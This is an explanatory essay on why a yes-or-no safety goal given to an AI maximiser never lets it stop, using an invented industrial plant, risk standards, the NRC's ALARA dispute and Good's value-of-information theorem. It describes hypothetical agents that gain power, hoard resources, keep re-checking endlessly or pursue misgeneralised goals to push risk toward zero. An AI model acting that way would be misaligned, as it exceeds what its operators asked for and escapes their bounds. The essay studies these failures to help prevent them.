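# Why "keep the plant safe" is not a yes-or-no objective for an AI, and what bounded and satisficing objectives do about it

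## What is an AI being asked to do when it is told to keep a plant safe?

An AI system that is told to prevent accidents at a factory, or to keep the lights on in a hospital, can only make a failure less likely. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, have pointed out that there is nearly always some further step that would reduce the chance a little more. So although the goal sounds like a yes-or-no matter, since an accident either happens or does not, it may give the system no reason to stop working on it.

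Much of the writing on this difficulty concerns two remedies. A bounded objective limits, for instance, the score the system can earn or the effort it may spend. A satisficing agent accepts any plan that is good enough and does not look for the best one. Both ideas draw on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and on automated planning, an older branch of AI research. The example throughout is an industrial plant with an AI in charge of its safety. The plant and all figures about it are invented.

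### Agents, plans and expected utility

*Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, such as a worm, a thermostat, a company or a country. Here "agent" means only a system that chooses its actions based on the results it expects, because the argument about safety goals concerns systems of that kind. A thermostat is not an agent in this sense, because it switches the heating on at a set temperature without forecasting anything. The AI at the plant is one, because it orders a new valve when it expects the replacement to make a leak less likely.

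Such an agent chooses a plan, or policy, which is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it may meet. One line of a plan might be "if the pressure in tank 2 passes the red mark, open the relief valve and call the shift engineer", and another might be "if the pressure sensor stops reporting, send someone to look". The same plan can lead to different outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the standard formal picture, in which the environment determines the probability of every possible outcome under each policy, and the actual outcome is a draw from that distribution. An outcome can cover as much as the problem requires, and for the plant it is the whole history of the year, including every shift and alarm.

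Utility is the number that an objective assigns to an outcome, and higher is better by that objective. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(plan) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker and an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the available plan with the highest expected utility.

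Expected utility is the prevailing account of how to choose means to an end, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists four problems for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. For a real plant, the main problem is probably imprecise probabilities, since nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly probability of sabotage. The invented plant doesn't have this problem because its probabilities are exact.

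### The instruction as a utility function

The most natural way to write "keep the plant safe" as a utility function is to give 1 to every year without an accident and 0 to every year with one. *Decisions under Uncertainty*, a set of slides on the same subject, has this recipe for simple goals in general: worlds that satisfy the goal get 1 and all the others get 0. One line of arithmetic then gives the expected utility of any plan:

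EU(plan) = 1 × P(no accident | plan) + 0 × P(accident | plan) = P(no accident | plan)

The expected utility is simply the probability of no accident, and a maximiser with this function picks whichever plan makes an accident least likely.

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, explain why a goal alone is too little to act on. A goal divides the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not. An agent therefore cannot use it to choose between two plans that both guarantee the goal, or to choose any plan when none can guarantee it. An AI told to keep a plant safe is always in the second situation, because no plan makes an accident impossible. It needs a finer measure, and for a purely two-valued goal the obvious one is the probability of achieving it. Wellman and Doyle note that chess programs have the same need in the middle of a game,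 when they must evaluate a position that neither side has yet won.

In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) showed that a higher probability of reaching the goal always means a higher expected utility only when the utility function is a step function, with one constant value wherever the goal holds and a lower constant value wherever it fails. So a manager who tells the agent to make accidents as unlikely as possible, and means it literally, has chosen this two-valued function, whether or not anyone writes it down, and has told the agent that nothing else about the year matters.

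That leaves out a lot. Two plans with the same accident risk rank as equal even if one costs ten times as much. A minor leak and an explosion both score 0 if both count as accidents. A year in which the agent halted production in January and nobody entered the site scores a perfect 1. Wellman and Doyle give the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get them late or slip on a peel along the way, so many outcomes with bananas are worse for it than many without.

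"Keep the plant safe" is what Haddawy and Hanks call a maintenance goal, one that has to hold continuously over a period. They reviewed three planning conferences of the 1990s and found that 55 of 67 papers on planning algorithms judged a plan only by whether the goal held when the plan finished. A plan under which the plant burned down in March and was running again by December would pass that test. This is why the function above scores the history of the year and not the state of the site on its last day.

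The numbers 1 and 0 are arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, multiplying all utilities by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which plan is best. When a function has only two values, switching to any other pair that gives the better outcome the higher number is a rescaling of this kind. If a designer worries that 0 is too mild a score for an accident and changes it to minus one billion, the agent behaves exactly as before, because it was already ranking its plans by accident risk alone. The size of the penalty matters only when the function also includes something else, such as money or lost output.

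### The invented plant

The plant has an endless list of possible causes of accidents, each a tenth as likely as the one before it. The yearly probability of an accident is 1 in 1,000 from valve failure, 1 in 10,000 from loss of outside power, 1 in 100,000 from a flood, and 1 in 1,000,000 from sabotage through a supplier. The list continues into causes that nobody has thought of yet. Two simplifications keep the sums easy: no two causes strike in the same year, so their probabilities add up, and dealing with a cause removes its share of the risk completely. Remaining risk is the probability of an accident after the measures taken so far.

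| Causes dealt with | Latest cause removed | Its yearly probability | Remaining yearly risk | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 1.11 in 1,000 | 0.99888889 |
| 1 | valve failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1.11 in 10,000 | 0.99988889 |
| 2 | loss of outside power | 1 in 10,000 | 1.11 in 100,000 | 0.99998889 |
| 3 | flood | 1 in 100,000 | 1.11 in 1,000,000 | 0.99999889 |
| 4 | sabotage through a supplier | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.11 in 10,000,000 | 0.99999989 |
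| … | … | a tenth of the last | a tenth of the last | closer to 1 |

The starting risk is the sum 1/1,000 + 1/10,000 + 1/100,000 and so on, or exactly 1 in 900. Each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so the absolute gains shrink fast. New valves add 0.001 to the expected utility, and protection against the saboteur adds 0.000001. But each row still has a higher expected utility than the row above it, so a maximiser prefers it. The utility function subtracts nothing for taking a further step, and it sets no level of safety that counts as enough.

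### Why the goal looks modest

This objective sounds modest. The standard example of a dangerous goal in the AI safety literature is "make as many paperclips as possible", which has no limit on where or when the paperclips are made. The plant goal covers one site for one year and doesn't call for growth in output, money or influence. Its maximum score is 1. It also seems possible to finish, because if nothing has gone wrong by the last night of December, the score is 1 and no further work could raise it.

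*Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. The plant goal is bounded in space and time but not in effort. The missing bound is easy to overlook because a top score of 1 seems to limit effort too. Arbital analyses a goal with the same structure, in which an enchanted broomstick has to fill a cauldron, and finds that the top score doesn't limit effort, because the agent's probability of success never reaches exactly 1 and more effort can always raise it a little. A companion entry, *Task-directed AGI*, distinguishes orders that an agent can carry out with bounded effort from goals that are "more and more fulfillable using more and more effort". In ordinary speech "keep the plant safe" is such an order, but it becomes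 one of these open-ended goals when an AI treats it as an expected utility to maximise.

The puzzle arises because the outcome has only two values, accident or no accident, while the agent chooses among plans that differ in their probability of avoiding an accident, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In December the score is 1 or 0, but in January, when the agent has to decide what to do, its options have probabilities such as 0.99988889, 0.99998889 and 0.99999889, and there is always another plan with a slightly higher one.

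In *A list of core AI safety problems*, the researcher who writes as davidad argues that an AI should not maximise expected value even when success is a plain yes or no to whether a catastrophe occurred, because in an uncertain world an agent can always make the desired outcome more probable by gaining power. The table supports part of this argument, that the risk can always be lowered. Whether the agent would lower it by gaining power or just by doing much more maintenance depends on what the remaining causes are and what the agent can do about them.

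### Written and learned objectives

All of this treats the objective as something that a person wrote down, which is true in classical planning. Modern systems mostly get their objectives in other ways, and Marklund and colleagues describe the main ones for an agent that maintains software. A designer can specify the score by hand, for instance as the number of tests that the code passes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the designer derives a score from that network. The score can also be based on a written list of principles, or on a mixture of all these. One of their cases is close to the invented plant: a coding agent looks after the software of an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. They call every such score a proxy, because it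 only approximates what the designer wants.

A proxy of this sort, even one that a network learned from data, is an explicit object that engineers can inspect and query. The trained agent is a separate object, and the goal it pursues may differ from the score used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two kinds of failure. In goal misspecification, the developer or user supplies an imperfect proxy. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong general lesson from its training. In the report's example, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

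*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes experiments in which a simulated mouse collects keys to open chests. In the test levels it could reach at most three chests, so a fourth key was useless, and the researchers took any surplus as a sign that the mouse valued keys too highly. Their results suggested that the trained agents had kept their skills but used them to pursue a goal that was not part of the training score. An agent that hoards sensors or spare pumps at a plant would be making the same kind of mistake, and the cause would not be in the written objective.

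Sometimes two goals cannot be distinguished using the training data, even in principle. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may have learned to predict either correctness or what a human engineer would say. Both policies are perfect in training, but they give different answers on code that would fool the engineer. At the plant, "no accident" and "no accident in the incident log" would be such a pair if every accident in the training data had been logged. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, adds that a small gap between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

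This distinction limits what we can conclude from the arithmetic above. If an engineer writes the two-valued function and attaches it to a maximiser, the ranking in the table follows with certainty. But if a plant manager types "keep the plant safe" to a language model, there may be no utility function to maximise. The model's response depends on dispositions it acquired in training. It might try to push the probability of safety towards 1, or it might do roughly what a competent safety engineer would do, including stopping work at the end of the day. Marklund and colleagues would class an agent trained to imitate such an engineer's actions separately from one trained on results, since only the second is scored on outcomes alone.

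## Is a plant ever simply safe or unsafe?

Safety engineers declare plants safe, so by "safe" they must mean something other than zero risk. Some of their definitions classify a plant as either safe or unsafe. Others treat safety as a matter of degree and leave a regulator, a court or a company to decide how much risk is tolerable. For an agent that can always find another way to lower the risk, the important part of each definition is the point, if there is one, at which the work is finished.

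### Definitions with two answers

Most computer scientists still use a distinction that Leslie Lamport drew in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property requires that something bad never happens while a program runs, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an endless sequence of states. A requirement is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can undo the violation. "The pressure in tank 2 never exceeds 20 bar" is a safety property, because a single moment at 21 bar breaks it permanently. "The relief valve eventually closes again" is a liveness property, because however long the valve has stood open, it may still close.

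An engineer can sometimes prove, without using probabilities, that every run of a model has such a property. But the proof covers only what the model contains. If the pressure sensor in the model always reports the true value, the proof doesn't apply when the real sensor sticks. It also doesn't apply to floods if the model leaves them out.

Control theorists ask a similar question about physical systems: is there a set of states that a controller can guarantee never to leave? Franco Blanchini reviewed the work on this in *Set Invariance in Control* (1999). Let x be the current state of the plant, u the controller's action, w a disturbance such as a change in the temperature of the cooling water, and f the model that gives the next state. A set S of states is safe in this sense if it contains no dangerous state and

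for every x in S there is an action u such that f(x, u, w) is in S for every w in W

Here W is the set of disturbances that the designer allows for. If the designer allows for cooling water up to 5 degrees warmer than usual and it arrives 8 degrees warmer, the guarantee no longer applies. A larger W covers more cases but shrinks the safe set, and if disturbances can be any size, there is usually no safe set. So the designer has to judge which disturbances are too improbable to include.

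Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, similarly describe reactor safety as staying within a narrow region of acceptable states over time. They trained a small language model to propose control-rod movements and ran each proposal in a reactor simulator. A run passed if the reactor's power ended close enough to its target. With 1,000 training examples, 6 per cent of runs ended within 1 per cent of the target, and with 100,000 examples, 92 per cent did. The controller as a whole therefore has only a success rate, even though each run either passes or fails. That rate applies only to the simulated conditions, which did not include sensor faults.

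A trip system implements the idea that a plant is either safe or unsafe. It monitors a few variables, such as pressure, temperature and reactor power, and shuts the plant down when one of them passes a fixed value. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) distinguishes this safety loop from the separate control loop that continually adjusts pumps and valves to hold, say, a tank's level. Engineers traditionally make the safety loop dependable with diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal proofs, and Bye notes that the nuclear industry has been sceptical of even conventional digital electronics there. US reactor regulations require trip settings at which the automatic action corrects an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit.

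All this works only if the designers have listed the right variables, the sensors and valves respond, and stopping is safe, which it isn't always. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and still needs cooling, and a hospital's power supply can't safely be turned off.

### Safety as a tolerable level of risk

Because those assumptions can fail, the main industrial standards define safety in terms of risk. *ISO/IEC Guide 51*, which gives the writers of safety standards a common vocabulary, defined safety in its 1999 edition as freedom from unacceptable risk, and in its 2014 edition as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The same plant could therefore be safe in one country and unsafe in another. The guide advises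 against using "safety" as a descriptive adjective where it adds nothing, since readers may take it as a guarantee, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) trace this way of thinking in the nuclear industry to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis in the late 1960s. Starr distinguished risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. He held that nobody can set a threshold without considering how the public perceives and values the risk. On this view, engineers can estimate a plant's risk but can't determine from engineering alone how much risk to allow.

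IEC 61508, a standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, turns a tolerable risk into a requirement for equipment, using four safety integrity levels. For a device that must act no more than about once a year, such as a typical trip, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when called on. For a device that works continuously, the level depends on the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

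| Integrity level | Probability of failing when called on | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Even level 4 permits some failures, though far fewer than people accept in ordinary software. Bye remarks that AI engineers may talk of correct answers 94 per cent of the time, while nuclear process control calls for failure rates of about one in a million.

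The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks what can go wrong with a whole reactor, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Guerra and Khlaaf describe how a 1975 study, WASH-1400, first answered these questions with numbers. Until then, designers had concentrated on another two-answer test, whether a plant could withstand a list of "design-basis accidents" without harm to people or the environment. WASH-1400 also examined less likely sequences of events and estimated probabilities at three stages: damage to the reactor core, release of radiation from the containment building, and illness or death among the people exposed.

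The NRC's 1986 policy statement then set goals for the last stage. For an average person living within a mile of a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the reactor should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Estimating deaths requires assumptions about wind, evacuation and medicine, so the agency also uses a simpler measure from an earlier stage, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. These goals are for the agency's own rule-making, and a plant that misses one is not operating illegally for that reason.

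Britain's Health and Safety Executive published more direct limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

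The invented plant's figures are for accidents, so to compare them with the British limits on the risk of death, we assume that an accident would kill any given worker with a probability of 1 in 20. The worker's yearly risk of death then starts at about 5.6 in 100,000, in the middle band. After the owners have dealt with valve failure and loss of outside power, it falls to about 5.6 in 10,000,000, which is broadly acceptable. The regulator would not normally press for more at that point, although the general legal duty to take reasonable precautions continues.

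### A duty limited by the word "reasonably"

The word "reasonably" limits a duty that would otherwise require an owner to keep reducing risk for as long as any reduction was possible. British courts defined it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported section of a mine road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop reducing the risk only when that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it.

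This rule gives a definite answer for the invented plant. Suppose that an accident would do £1 billion of harm, that each protective measure costs £100,000 a year, and that "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit. New valves avert an expected £1 million of harm a year, ten times their cost, so they are required. Backup power averts £100,000 a year, so it is required at any cost up to £300,000. Flood protection averts only £10,000 a year, a tenth of its cost, so the owners may stop after the first two measures.

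But the stopping point depends on what precautions cost. If an AI could carry out each measure for £2,000 a year, the same rule would also require flood protection and the defence against sabotage. The sabotage defence averts £1,000 a year, and the owners must spend up to £3,000 to achieve that. Cheaper labour and planning move the limit further down the list, but it stays finite as long as every measure costs something and the calculation includes that cost.

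American nuclear law combines a similar duty with a minimum that does not depend on cost. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires. It also held that adequate protection need not mean zero risk, and that the commission may weigh costs when it requires more than that minimum. For radiation, the extra duty has been to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA.

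### The dispute over ALARA

ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model of radiation, in which the probability of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and reaches zero only at zero dose. So there is always a smaller dose with a smaller risk, just as there is always another cause to deal with at the invented plant.

President Trump's executive order 14300, of 23 May 2025, told the NRC to reconsider both the model and the principle, and to consider replacing them with fixed limits. The agency responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The NRC complains that licensees have often applied dose reductions "without a reasonable stopping point". It argues that the test of reasonableness has gradually turned into an expectation that licensees should use any available way of reducing the dose. It adds that companies vary widely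 in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that they generally spend well above the agency's published value.

This is a human example of the problem with the AI's goal. In 2021 the same agency explained that ALARA requires a licensee only to take reasonable measures, not to reach an absolute minimum dose or use every possible method. But a company that has to guess what an inspector will call reasonable has an incentive to do more than the rule requires. A language model told to keep a plant safe might face a similar incentive if the people who rate its work punish every accident and never object to excessive caution.

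The NRC has less evidence for its complaint than its wording suggests. The agency was answering an order that had already criticised the principle, and it argued mostly from its own regulatory experience. In its draft analysis, the agency estimates that the new rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is little for an entire industry, though it says it could not quantify every benefit.

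The agency considered and rejected a "go/no-go" system, in which a dose below the limit would simply be acceptable. Such a limit makes sense for injuries like skin damage, which do not occur below a threshold dose, but nobody has established a threshold for cancer. According to one analysis the agency cites, any such threshold is no higher than 1 rem (a unit of dose), while the yearly limit for workers is 5 rem. In 1991 the agency set that limit so that a worker's risk of fatal cancer from radiation would roughly match the risk of death in other industries, not to mark the dose at which harm begins.

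Even a threshold that seems settled can change. The NRC limits the radiation dose to the lens of the eye based on the understanding that cataracts appear only above a certain dose. Recent research suggests that this threshold may be lower than experts thought, or that cataracts may occur at random, as cancers do. An American advisory council has recommended reducing the yearly limit from 15 rem to 5. The NRC considers the findings preliminary and proposes no change.

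The NRC proposes to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", a series of dose levels below the legal limits at which particular precautions become compulsory. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) gives dose measurement and safety training as examples, which a licensee would have to provide if it expected doses above certain percentages of a limit. Each level is a yes-or-no test, so a licensee can know when it has done enough. The agency also wants to use a single criterion of 10 rem instead of accident standards such as "well within" a limit.

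Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, says that the change makes the rules clearer without lowering safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Reuters that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money, as reported in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Before the proposal, Guerra and Khlaaf objected that governments were reconsidering ALARA under pressure from AI companies that need electricity, without a well-tested alternative. The reform would change more than wording, since the agency also proposes higher limits on doses from radioactive effluent, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

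Lyman and the agency both accept the linear model as the best available, and so agree that a lower dose is probably safer. They disagree about whether the law should require anyone to pursue the last small reductions in dose. Better radiation science could narrow the disagreement but probably can't end it, because it is also about how much money and effort a small reduction in risk is worth.

The US Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*. The NRC's own rule was still a proposal when public comments closed on 31 August 2026. Four days earlier, Brumfiel's (2026) *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* reported that the agency was preparing to adopt it. The radiation rule was apparently still not final in October. FedScoop's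 *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported that month that the agency called a different rule, on reusing government test data, the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order.

### What people claim when they call a plant safe

Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson distinguish two senses of "safe" in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006). Something is safe in the absolute sense if it carries no risk of harm, and in the relative sense if somebody has reduced or controlled the risk to a tolerable level. Regulators nearly always mean the relative sense, but a worried neighbour who asks whether the plant is safe may well mean the absolute one.

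They also argue that a low estimate of risk isn't enough to make a plant safe, because safety also depends on how well anyone knows the risk. Two plants might each have an estimated accident risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, with one estimate based on decades of operating records for the plant's design and the other on a computer model of a new design. Most people would call the first plant safer.

Hansson went further in *Safety Is an Inherently Inconsistent Concept* (2012), where he concluded that no single definition can meet all the reasonable demands that people make on the word. It is easy to see the strain in ordinary speech. "The plant is safe" sounds like a statement that nobody needs to worry, yet "the plant is safe, and next year it will be safer" sounds perfectly sensible too. For anyone who has to write an objective for an AI, this means that no amount of care in defining "safe" will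 recover a single hidden meaning. The writer has to choose one, and to fix at least the following:

- **Probability.** How likely may the bad event be? The core damage figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year answers this for one event.
- **Severity.** Which events count? A design can have a low risk of a large radiation release and a higher risk of core damage, if its containment building is strong.
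- **Period.** The invented plant's initial risk of 1.11 in 1,000 a year amounts to about 4 per cent over forty years. An international commission recommends that workers receive no more than 2 rem a year on average over five years, with at most 5 rem in any one year. A worker who receives 3 rem every year stays within the American yearly limit of 5 rem and exceeds the five-year average.
- **Boundary.** Someone has to decide whether a crash involving a delivery lorry ten miles away is an accident at the plant. The NRC's safety goals use one mile for prompt deaths and ten for cancer.
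- **Confidence.** How sure must anyone be of the estimate? Guerra and Khlaaf note that WASH-1400 overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and that its data on equipment reliability were uncertain.

An AI could satisfy the instruction on one of these dimensions while doing worse on another. For instance, even with a limit on the probability of accidents, the yes-or-no objective would still treat a minor leak and an explosion alike.

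### How a trip value settles the question in advance

Engineers make most of these choices before the plant starts and record the result as a trip value. In the invented plant's list, for example, valve failure has a yearly accident probability of 1 in 1,000. Suppose that figure comes from the valve on tank 2 sticking once in ten years on average, and the existing trip failing to act on 1 in 100 of those occasions.

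The owners now adopt a risk limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for the whole plant, or 2 in 10,000. All other causes account for 1.11 in 10,000, which leaves about 0.89 in 10,000 for the valve. The trip has to act only about once in ten years, so its allowed failure rate each time it acts is ten times that, or 8.9 in 10,000. That requires equipment of integrity level 3. If they install a trip that fails 5 times in 10,000, the valve's share falls to 0.5 in 10,000 and the plant's total to about 1.6 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

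Next the owners choose the pressure at which the trip acts. The tank could burst above 20 bar. After the valve sticks, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a second, and the trip takes 4 seconds to relieve it, so the pressure can climb another 2 bar after the trip is triggered. The sensor may also read up to 0.4 bar too low. The highest acceptable setting is therefore 20 − 2 − 0.4 = 17.6 bar, and the owners choose 17. Normal pressure is 12 bar. Setting the trip at 13 would give a wider margin, but small fluctuations would then shut the plant down repeatedly, and every shutdown and restart has its own risks.

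From then on, the device checks only whether the reading is above 17 bar. All the judgements about probability went into setting that threshold: the choice of a 1 in 5,000 limit, the estimate of how often valves stick, and the assumption that no sensor is off by more than 0.4 bar. If any of them is wrong, the device will still give a clear yes or no, but a reading below 17 bar will no longer mean that the plant meets its target.

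Watching a variable can also protect against causes that a list would miss. The trip will act on excess pressure from a stuck valve, a saboteur or something nobody has thought of, as long as the pressure shows in tank 2 and rises no faster than the designers assumed. It will not respond to a flood that submerges the control room but leaves the pressure at 12 bar.

The trip stops at 17 bar because it follows a fixed rule and makes no forecasts, like the thermostat in the earlier example. An agent with the goal of keeping the pressure below 17 bar still couldn't be certain of success. After replacing the valve, it could try to raise the probability further by testing the sensor more often, inspecting the spare parts, or investigating the company that made them.

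## Why would the agent watch ever more remote variables?

An agent that has to protect a tank can nearly always lower the risk a little further, and more information can't make its expected results worse if gathering it has no downside. So it may investigate the maker of a spare part, then move on to more remote things like the electricity grid, the weather and even national politics, without any interest in them for their own sake.

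### Gains that shrink but never reach zero

Dealing with cause number n on the invented plant's list raises the expected utility by 1 in 10^(n+2), so the gain falls from one in a million for the fourth cause to one in a trillion for the tenth. A maximiser still prefers a plan that deals with the tenth cause, though most people would treat that gain as zero. If the maximiser can always add another measure, there is no best plan, because dealing with one more cause would improve any plan.

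The agent still works on the valve. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a "resource balance principle" for dividing limited resources. The last unit of a resource should add as much expected utility in one use as in any other, since otherwise the agent would gain by moving some of it. Suppose that every 20 hours of work on a cause now cuts its remaining probability by 90%, instead of removing the cause outright. The next hour of work then reduces the risk most where the remaining probability is highest. The agent begins with 20 hours on the valve, which brings the valve's risk down to 1 in 10,000, the same as the risk of losing outside power. It splits the next 40 hours equally between those two, which brings both down to 1 in 100,000, the same as the flood. It reaches the saboteur after 120 hours and the tenth cause after 900, or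 a little over five weeks of continuous work. By then it has spent 180 hours on the valve.

Even with a finite list of causes to watch, an agent can keep working to reduce its own doubt that the goal has been met. In Nate Soares's version of the broomstick and the cauldron, the broomstick is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full and still has time and buckets to spare. Even if the cauldron has been full for some time, the broomstick will use them to reduce the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance that it isn't, for instance by fetching more water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

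*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a similar agent, whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each test is worth much less than the one before. But if no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent will keep testing and will acquire more resources to test with.

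A single new valve at the plant is enough to start such a series. Suppose the valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden fault, and each independent inspection would find nine out of ten faults. After one clean inspection the chance of a fault is about 1 in 10,000, after two it is about 1 in 100,000, and so on. The chance shrinks in the same steps as in the list of causes.

### Why free information can't hurt

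Much of this extra work consists of looking. The value of information is the amount by which an observation raises the expected utility of the best available plan. Let a stand for the acts open to the agent and e for the possible results of an observation. If the observation is free, then

the sum, over all results e, of P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

where "max" picks the best act. The left side is the value of choosing after looking, and the right side is the value of choosing straight away.

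The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, and it is short. Call the act that seems best before the observation a*. After any result e the agent can still choose a*, and it will switch only to an act that has a higher expected utility given e. So for every result

max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e)

We multiply both sides by P(e) and sum over all results. The left side becomes the value of choosing after looking. The right side becomes the average of EU(a* | e), which is EU(a*), the value of choosing now.

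Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey also proved that an agent can expect to benefit from free knowledge, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note left unpublished at his death in 1930. The classic version of the argument assumes that the agent learns something for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to observations that only make something more or less probable, which is what most sensors provide.

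The plant example helps show when the gain is greater than zero. Suppose the valve and the backup generator both need work one morning, but only one crew is on site. The grid has a 1 in 20 chance of failing that day. The table gives the day's accident risk in millionths, again using invented figures.

| Where the crew goes | Grid holds | Grid fails | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the valve | 1 | 50 | 3.45 |
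| To the generator | 5 | 10 | 5.25 |
| Wherever a reliable grid forecast makes best | 1 | 10 | 1.45 |

Without a forecast, the agent should send the crew to the valve. A reliable forecast lowers the risk from 3.45 to 1.45 in a million, so its value is 2 in a million.

The forecast is valuable because it can change the decision. In general, the inequality is strict when no single act is best after every possible result, and otherwise the two sides are equal. Here the generator is the better choice only if the chance of a grid failure is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A forecast that could move the chance only to 3 or 7 per cent would have no value, because the crew would go to the valve either way.

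An agent with one crew and two places to send it has little reason to watch remote variables, since an election result hardly changes the chance of a power cut this afternoon. But an agent that divides its hours among many causes can respond to much smaller changes. In the earlier example, if the probability of a flood doubled, the agent would need about six more hours to bring it level with the other causes. A 1 per cent rise in that probability would justify about five more minutes. When the agent can make such small adjustments, almost any relevant news changes the best plan slightly, and so has some value.

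The theorem applies only if the agent revises its probabilities correctly, expects to act well on what it learns, and can observe something without changing it. Opening a valve to inspect it may damage the seal, and a saboteur who notices the inspection may try another route. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and uses the proof's presuppositions to explain why. Bostrom adds that the usual model ignores the possibility that other agents can see what the agent knows. He also notes that when information takes time to acquire or space to store, an agent may prefer to know less, especially if it can get reliable advice from an expert. The theorem therefore applies most directly to an agent with cheap sensors and idle computing time.

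### Which variables are worth observing?

Good's theorem doesn't identify which variables can help. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test that requires only a diagram of causes and effects, without probabilities. The diagram contains the agent's decision, its utility and the other variables, with arrows from causes to their effects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent sees the variable before it acts.

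For the plant, the diagram might look like this:

politics → supplier → grid → valve → accident

weather → grid

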